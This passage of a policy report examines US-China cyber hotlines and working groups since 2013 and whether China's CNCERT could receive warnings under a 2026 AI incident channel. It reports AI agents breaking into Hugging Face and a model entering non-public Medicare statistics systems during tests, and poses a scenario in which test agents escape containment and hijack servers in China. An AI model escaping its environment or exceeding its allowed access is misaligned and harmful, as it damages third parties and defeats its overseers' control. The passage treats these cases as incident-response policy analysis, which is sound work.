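Rauscher and Zhou considered the project a success because the two sides had talked, understood each other better and agreed on advice. That judgment is fair but limited, because companies were free to ignore the advice and the experts had not measured whether spam fell. The institute then moved on to hacking, which a government might itself be carrying out. *Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking* proposed joint industry groups to prepare for and analyse international incidents, with roles for CNCERT and US-CERT.

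### An indictment ends the working group

The official Cyber Working Group first met on 8 July 2013 and lasted ten months. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese army hacking unit, over intrusions at American companies. The department had never before indicted state-sponsored hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*. China immediately suspended the group, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited a "lack of sincerity" on the American side in *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014).

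The ministry's statement covered only the working group and did not mention CNCERT. US-CERT may therefore have kept sending its roughly eight reports a month and getting answers, but no public figures show whether it did.

The quarrel also made unofficial contact harder. An unnamed Chinese security expert told Cao (2014), in *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks*, that it was a bad time for institutes from the two countries to hold conferences. But Zhu Qichao, a scholar at China's National University of Defense Technology, argued in *中美网络安全战略博弈* (2014) that unofficial talks, which usually stop once official ones begin, should continue alongside them so that people could still talk if a government walked out.

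Zhu also advised China to collect chains of evidence about attacks from American territory, so that it could answer any further indictment in kind. CNCERT's accusations a decade later look much like what Zhu proposed, though there is no evidence that the article influenced them.

Daniel Russel, a senior American diplomat, told Pennington (2014), in *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, that the United States would ask to revive the group at the next annual dialogue, in July. A year later the two countries still had no agreement on cyberspace. Segal (2015), in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, pointed out that none of the 127 outcomes they listed from their 2015 dialogue was a cyber agreement.

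### Nine months to set up an email address

In September 2015, sixteen months after the suspension, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also agreed that each side should promptly answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

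The agreement also provided for a hotline to escalate "issues that may arise in the course of responding to such requests", according to White House wording quoted in the emptywheel blog post *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015). The post compared the hotline to the nuclear "red phone" between Washington and Moscow, but under that wording its main use would have been more modest, to complain about a request that had gone badly.

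China put an official of ministerial rank in charge of its side of the talks, and the Ministry of Public Security took part, according to USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation*. The first meeting took place in Washington in December 2015. At the second, in Beijing in June 2016, the American official Suzanne Spaulding said the two sides had set up temporary email addresses for sharing information and were working on permanent ones, according to Reuters' *U.S. sees progress in latest cyber talks with China* (2016). Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* reported that the two sides were still planning the hotline.

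Engineers can create an email address in minutes, so the nine-month delay was probably political or bureaucratic. The delay is even more surprising because US-CERT had been sending reports to CNCERT since at least early 2013. The new arrangement put senior officials in charge of that contact, and each step presumably needed their approval.

The plans became more practical. At a later round, according to Executive Gov, the two sides proposed to exchange malicious internet addresses and malware samples, and to tell each other whether the material had been useful. In October 2017 they agreed to continue the partnership (Nicholas 2017, *Reports*). Neither government seems to have published the number of requests or the results of the twice-yearly reviews, which would have been the best available evidence of how quickly Chinese agencies answer American requests.

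### Did the 2015 promise reduce hacking?

Chinese break-ins at foreign organisations fell steeply around this time. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, counted 262 network break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were at American organisations. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall over two years at 90%.

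FireEye's monthly figures need careful reading because they count "active" intrusions. A total of 262 break-ins over 40 months is about 6.5 new ones a month, so a monthly count above 70 almost certainly includes intruders who had entered earlier. If each stayed for 11 months, the count would be:

6.5 × 11 ≈ 72

If victims learned to evict intruders after three months, the count would fall by more than 70%, to about 20, even if Chinese groups broke in as often as before. FireEye's figures may therefore partly reflect better defence.

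The stronger reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline is that it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that FireEye's figures did not prove the deal was working.

FireEye offered three explanations for the decline. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, which would have reduced freelance theft. Security companies had exposed several hacking groups in detail since early 2013. The US government had also begun to punish economic espionage, first with the May 2014 indictment and later with the threat of sanctions. Some Obama officials gave the indictment much of the credit, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in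 Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing of the decline fits both the indictment and Xi's reforms.

One group of hackers apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. It also continued to take over servers in the United States, presumably to use in attacks on other countries.

China's promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, so even a perfect count of break-ins could not show whether China kept it. Between August 2015 and March 2016, a group inside an American technology company's network gathered data on navigation software, apparently to send it abroad. Such data could have military or commercial uses. Fortune (2015) called the first reports on compliance mixed, while security executives and government advisers interviewed by Reuters in June 2016 thought China appeared to be keeping its word. The agreement may have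 helped keep the number of break-ins down, but it cannot have started the decline.

### Three lines to Moscow

The United States and Russia announced their own arrangement in June 2013. It linked the two governments at three levels, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET*.

| Link | Who was at each end | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Response teams | US-CERT and its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of malware details and other indicators that seemed to come from the other's territory |
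| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow | Formal questions about an incident of national concern |
| Secure voice line | The US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Direct talks in a crisis that a cyber incident had caused |

Suppose malware that seemed to come from a Russian server had shut down an American power station. US-CERT could have sent the technical details to the Russian team and asked for help stopping the attack. If the damage looked deliberate, the State Department could have formally asked Moscow whether it knew anything. Either side could have used the voice line if it began to fear retaliation. Each message would have reached someone with the authority to act on it, whereas CNCERT, in the weapons case, could have done little with a complaint about the Chinese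 army.

The arrangement also relied on existing equipment. The two countries had connected their nuclear centres in 1987 and staffed them around the clock, and the voice line became part of the existing hotline. By contrast, Washington and Beijing were still exchanging temporary email addresses nine months after their agreement. A link that also serves to prevent nuclear war should be harder to give up in a quarrel over hacking.

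A US-Russian working group later discussed how to put the measures into practice, according to a statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project. The links faced their hardest test in 2016, when the United States accused Russia of using hacking to interfere in its presidential election. The plans from 2013 cannot show how the links performed then. Even if a warning reached Moscow, that would prove only that the line worked, and calling it a success would require evidence that the Russians changed course because of the warning.

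### Which accusations closed a channel?

Unlike the accusation that led to the 2014 suspension, others in the same period did not cut off contact. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed a Chinese army unit for years of corporate theft, and in May the Pentagon accused the Chinese military directly. The working group still held its first meeting that July, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks embarrassed the United States. In 2015 American officials privately blamed Beijing for stealing the records of more than 22 million current and former government workers, but the talks of June 2016 went ahead.

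The threat of sanctions in 2015 may even have helped bring about that September's agreement. Washington had not yet imposed them, so China could hope to avoid them by negotiating. After the indictment, China had nothing to bargain for unless the Justice Department dropped the charges, which China demanded and did not get. This explanation fits the dates, but it is based on only one suspension.

Criminal charges may also have become less disruptive since then. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk in September 2026, despite Xu Zewei's extradition in April and the seizure of the QScan and QTRouter domains in August.

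Contact between technicians may survive disputes better than contact between officials, but the evidence is thin. CNCERT's engineers have kept attending APCERT meetings through later disputes, while FIRST suspended its Russian teams in 2022, closing one route through which they could have stayed in touch with American colleagues. A much better test would be whether CNCERT still answered US-CERT in the summer of 2014, which only the two teams know.

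The clearest pattern is that governments shared routine cases more readily than serious ones. US-CERT gave CNCERT 32 routine cases in four months, but CNCERT learned of a far more important matter, the alleged theft of weapons designs, from a newspaper. A new channel could have the same problem even if it were never suspended, because a government may still decide that a serious warning would reveal too much.

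These three precedents are a small sample, and all involve the United States. The public record probably makes them look worse than they were, because foreign ministries announce suspensions while routine emails between teams go unpublicized. None of these channels is known to have carried a report of an AI incident. All of them dealt with hacking, where the government receiving a complaint might also be the attacker.

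## Could CNCERT handle warnings about AI incidents?

CNCERT could handle the simplest warnings about AI incidents, such as a list of Chinese servers taken over by a runaway AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself). It accepts reports at any hour and can reach the companies that run the servers. It would be a poor recipient for details of what an advanced model can do or how it works. It also lacks the power over AI developers and the access to leaders that the most serious warnings would require. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 may not involve CNCERT, since neither government has named the office that will answer.

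### "AI incidents" and "SI incidents"

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Donald Trump prefers because he dislikes the term AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council did not use it. The difference is probably harmless, but if somebody later took "super intelligence" in its usual sense of a system far more capable than people, the channel could exclude less capable systems that can also do damage.

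The announcements contain little else about the channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more specific before the summit. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September he proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty, and the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

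On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that the governments would also exchange good testing practices. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document specified who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should follow one.

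Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it does not mention the channel. Neither government seems to have confirmed whether the November dialogue took place.

Countries will find it hard to agree on which incidents should trigger a warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed, so few people would call this a national security event. But if a Chinese model had done the same to an American agency, the US government would surely have wanted a warning.

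Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* sets a similarly high threshold, defining an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This keeps out trivial reports, but a channel reserved for such events might go unused for years, and Elmgren and Koh also want regular traffic to keep it working. Routine exchanges between technicians would need a lower threshold than alerts to ministers.

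A channel limited to each country's own models would also miss some incidents. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals, China may not know about it, and the United States would be the one able to report it.

### Who could answer in Beijing?

No Chinese body has everything the channel needs. The grades below are judgments based mainly on Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on which agencies matter in each country.

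| Possible counterpart | Round-the-clock staffing | AI expertise | Authority over developers | Access to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak, through the CAC |
| CAC | Unknown | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Foreign ministry | Unknown | Weak | Weak | Some |
| MIIT | Unknown | Some | Some | Some |
| He Lifeng's economic team | Unknown | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Probably none | Strong, through its members | None | Informal |

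CNCERT does best on staffing because it advertises a 24-hour reporting line. The ministries may well have people on duty at night, but none seems to have announced a desk for AI incidents.

The CAC has the most direct power over developers. Companies need to register generative AI services with it, and it requires security assessments from those that build large language models. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings to reach top leaders quickly.

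The foreign ministry led China's side in the first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, with the CAC and MIIT in support, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society agrees about the Chinese side but is harsher about the American team, which it considers a group of generalists without the backing of an institution that could test models. The foreign ministry can carry a message, but it lacks the technical staff to assess one and the rank to give orders to the CAC.

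MIIT sets industrial policy and technical standards, and it already receives companies' reports of software flaws. But it would have to work with the CAC on anything concerning a model's release.

He Lifeng's team is currently the strongest candidate to run the political side of the channel. China's commerce ministry said the September AI talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and can presumably get a message to Xi. But he does not regulate AI, and his main business with Washington is tariffs. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two leaders extended it by only two months. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI channel could be suspended, as the cyber working group was in 2014.

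The China AI Safety and Development Association, announced in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but the association itself does not. Its experts could help to interpret a warning, but they could not order a company to switch off a model in an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the foreign ministry host the Chinese end jointly with the relevant CAC departments, or that the CAC lead. They do not mention CNCERT, but it already works for the CAC, so it would be an obvious choice for the night desk in either arrangement. It would need standing permission to act on a technical warning before anyone senior had read it. If a message has to pass through four offices, and each has a 90% chance of forwarding it within an hour, the chance that all four do so is only 66%.

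The American side has the same weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has agreements with the leading American companies but no power over what they release. Elmgren and Koh propose putting the State Department in charge, with CAISI supporting it. CNCERT usually deals with response teams such as CISA, which would have to pass any question about a model's behaviour to someone else.

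### Who wrote the AI safety framework?

The best evidence that CNCERT knows something about AI is its role in writing the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China published on 15 September 2025. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, credits CNCERT with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) states that CNCERT led the drafting. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) calls CNCERT a joint developer. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, led work on the first version in 2024.

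So CNCERT had the lead role, at least as convener. It is less clear how much of the content its staff wrote. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, flaws that spread from one open-source model to others built on it, and loss of human control. Asia Society considers it the nearest thing China has to an official classification of the risks from the most advanced models. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also calls for countries to share information about new AI threats. The framework would at least give CNCERT and a foreign team a common list of things that can go wrong.

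Listing risks is much easier than testing a model for them. Sheehan and Singer judge that China lags behind the United States in evaluating advanced models, and find some of the proposed remedies thin. The framework recommends only more assessment of the flaws that spread between open-source models. Nothing in it shows that CNCERT could tell from an agent's logs whether the agent had malfunctioned or followed instructions.

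The call for international sharing is also weak evidence that CNCERT may share. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, partly because China released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before a UN General Assembly meeting. China's 2025 national emergency plan is a little more encouraging. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh, so Chinese officials have a domestic reason to want early warning.

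### What each warning would give away

AI risk information ranges from press releases to a company's most valuable secrets. As with information about ordinary cyberattacks, a sender can judge each kind by what Chinese intelligence would gain from reading it.

| Information | Example | What a rival could do with it | Should CNCERT get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts about an incident | A company's statement that its agent entered a foreign website | Nothing new | Yes |
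| Indicators of an attack by AI agents | Addresses of hijacked servers, file fingerprints, times | Little, if the sender removes the attack code | Yes, within the hour |
| Unpatched flaw | A weakness that an agent found in widely used software | Break into any machine that runs it | Only after a fix, or as advice on what to switch off |
| Dangerous capability finding | A test in which a model gave real help with a biological weapon | Learn which model to steal or what to ask it | No; the bare conclusion could go to political leaders |
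| Model internals | Weights, training methods, the workings of safety filters | Copy the model or defeat its safeguards | No |

Public facts are worth sending even though CNCERT could read them in the news. A direct message shows which version of events the sender vouches for and gives CNCERT someone to contact with questions.

Sharing indicators takes more care in an AI incident than in a phishing case. An agent can write new code for each target, so a file fingerprint may be out of date within hours. A description of the agent's behavior, such as the order in which it searches a machine, stays useful for longer but reveals more about the agent. Recorded traffic can be riskier to share. If the agent broke in through a previously unknown flaw that it discovered, the recording may contain a working attack, and the sender could disclose the flaw without meaning to.

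Suppose the gain from sharing indicators without the attack code is five times the possible loss. Sharing is then worthwhile if the sender is at least 17% confident that CNCERT will be discreet (1 ÷ (1 + 5)). For a capability finding, the loss might be nine times the gain, which would raise the threshold to 90%. These ratios are guesses, but no plausible change to them would put the two kinds of information in the same category.

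However much American officials trusted CNCERT, they could not freely send it the results of classified AI tests. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the tests that determine which models count as especially dangerous in cyberattacks are classified, according to Asia Society. The US Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since 2024.

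Asia Society suggests that weapons risks such as nuclear proliferation may nevertheless be the easiest subject for early technical talks, because neither country wants terrorists to learn how to make such weapons. It considers cyber operations much more sensitive, given American complaints about Chinese hacking. This is awkward for CNCERT, which specializes in cybersecurity, the subject on which the two countries trust each other least, and has no known expertise in biology or nuclear physics.

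Stolen models are a partial exception to the rule about internals. If criminals stole an American model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its developer could give CNCERT fingerprints of the files without revealing the weights. CNCERT could then ask Chinese hosting companies to look for exact copies. The search would miss copies that had been compressed or trained further, since either step changes the fingerprint.

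CNCERT's follow-up questions could also cause friction. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. A CNCERT engineer who asked how a runaway agent worked might only want to stop it, but the American receiving the question would have no way to know that.

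### Twelve servers in China

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Suppose something similar happens at another American laboratory. On a Friday evening, Washington time, agents in a security test escape their closed environment and attack a software platform in France. They hijack 40 servers around the world to relay their traffic, including 12 in China, mostly at a university in Shanghai. After three hours the laboratory notices and shuts down the model. The agents stop, but the programs they left on the hijacked servers keep running.

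The first message to CNCERT could be short. It would list the 12 addresses, the times of the break-ins, the fingerprints of the leftover programs and the 28 servers outside China. It would say that the agents had escaped from a test and that no US agency had directed them. It would ask CNCERT to have the 12 servers disconnected, preserve their logs and look for others.

CNCERT would not need to know anything about the model to do this. It would be Saturday morning in China, and CNCERT could call the university and the network operators, much as it did in the memcached case. It could also ask the operators which other Chinese machines had communicated with the 28 foreign servers. If it found nine more victims, the Americans would learn something they could not have discovered alone. They could then check from outside that the 12 servers had gone quiet.

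Chinese officials would first have to believe that the attack was an accident. From Shanghai it would look like American software breaking into a Chinese university, which CVERC has accused the NSA of doing before. A warning would be much more convincing if it arrived before China noticed the attack. Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the United States would volunteer such a warning in 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, receiving one should raise their confidence in an accident to 80%. Once China has found the intruders and complained, almost anyone would call the attack an accident. If the United States would do so in 90% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, the explanation raises their confidence only to about 53%.

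The logs would also be a problem, because they might contain passwords from the French platform, the agents' commands and a flaw that nobody has fixed. An American team that asked CNCERT to preserve them would be asking a Chinese government agency to keep this material, and could not check who copied it. But the agents had already put it on Chinese machines, where the university might find it anyway. The team should therefore assume the material has been exposed, tell the French platform to change its passwords and warn the maker of the flawed software.

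CNCERT might also give an incomplete answer. If one of the nine extra victims was a military research institute, CNCERT would probably leave it out. It would still have strong reason to clean the institute's machine, so the omission would harm the investigation more than the incident response.

Finally, CNCERT could publish a report that an American AI had attacked a Chinese university. The report would be accurate, and much of its evidence would have come from the American warning. A laboratory that foresaw this might urge Washington not to send the warning, which would leave the programs running on the 12 servers.

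CNCERT would face a harder test if the case were reversed and a Chinese company's agents escaped through servers in Ohio. It could warn the Americans only if the company admitted the escape to someone in the government, and it would presumably also need the CAC's approval. Elmgren and Koh describe the systems for reporting AI incidents inside both countries as underdeveloped.

### Would anyone pick up?

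Sceptics can point to China's poor record of using crisis hotlines. China did not answer calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' armed forces have a separate telephone link, which China left unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. The two countries have negotiated several such links, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis, according to War on the Rocks. A government that relied on a hotline nobody answered could lose hours in which it might have tried something else.

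Speed is another objection. Elmgren and Koh point out that a call over the military link requires 48 hours' notice. If an agent doubled the number of machines it controlled every six hours, it would control 256 times as many by the end of that period.

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A better communication line would not solve this problem, and an unexpected alert at three in the morning could itself cause alarm. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, warns that distrust between the governments could delay progress. An American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that past efforts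 turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns that they could gradually lead to enforceable limits on American companies. That risk is a reason to keep the channel voluntary, as Elmgren and Koh recommend.

Supporters argue that the channel costs very little and that governments tend to build such channels only after a scare. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their messages were. Leaders later used it during the Six Day War and other emergencies, according to Lawfare. LaRoche also cites the Cold War contacts as a model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find encouragement in the talks that the American and Chinese armed forces hold on safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can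 last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. Chan thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, which is close to what CNCERT already does with foreign teams.

The sceptics' evidence is stronger against a channel for negotiating in a crisis than against a channel for warnings, because a warning can be useful even if nobody replies. China could ignore a call about Belgrade without much harm to itself, but if it ignored a list of 12 hijacked servers, the servers would stay hijacked. CNCERT's engineers could disconnect them even while their government refused to speak to Washington, provided that somebody had given them permission in advance.

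### Needing less trust

A fixed form for messages would deal with part of LaRoche's objection. It could have boxes for the time, the systems involved, whether the incident is continuing, what the sender has already done and what it wants the recipient to do. The sender would also mark whether it considers the event an accident, misuse by criminals or unexplained. Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing schemes for classifying AI incidents, such as one from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Another starting point would be the categories in the framework that CNCERT helped to write, which Chinese officials would have little reason to object to.

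The sender could then disclose the details in stages. In the Shanghai case, the first message would contain only what CNCERT needed to disconnect the servers. A description of the agents' behaviour could follow the next day if CNCERT had acted and found more victims. The sender would withhold details of the flaw until it was fixed. The first message could also include a fingerprint of the sender's full internal report, a short code that would change if anybody altered a word. If the sender released the report a month later, CNCERT could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it.

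China's foreign ministry should get the same notice at the same time. Otherwise it might first hear about the agents through a complaint from a university president, or from the MSS. When CISA sends the form to CNCERT, the State Department could send it to the foreign ministry with the same reference number. Neither agency should have to wait for the other, since the involvement of senior officials seems to have slowed the 2015 arrangement.

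Regular drills would show whether the channel worked before anyone depended on it. The most useful drill would start without notice on a weekend night and simulate an incident caused by a laboratory in one of the two countries, a scenario that APCERT's exercises give teams no reason to include. Each side would learn how long the other took to reply and whether the person on duty was allowed to say anything.

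The two governments could also agree not to use notices in public accusations. Elmgren and Koh already want to keep attribution out of the channel, and CNCERT needs such a rule more than most teams do because it publishes accusations itself. This promise would be easier to police than a promise of secrecy because a breach would be public. If CNCERT quoted an American notice in a report about American hacking, the United States would see it and stop sending notices.

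A neutral intermediary is harder to arrange. FIRST has members on both sides but must obey American law, as Huawei's case showed. A response team in a country such as Singapore could forward indicators without naming the laboratory they came from, though this would add a delay and let another party see them. Elmgren and Koh prefer a channel with only two parties for similar reasons. An intermediary might be more useful after the emergency, if the two sides disagreed about what had happened. The university in Shanghai could give it sealed copies of the 12 servers' disks. A Chinese agency could still make its own copies first, but if either government later altered the evidence, the other could prove it.
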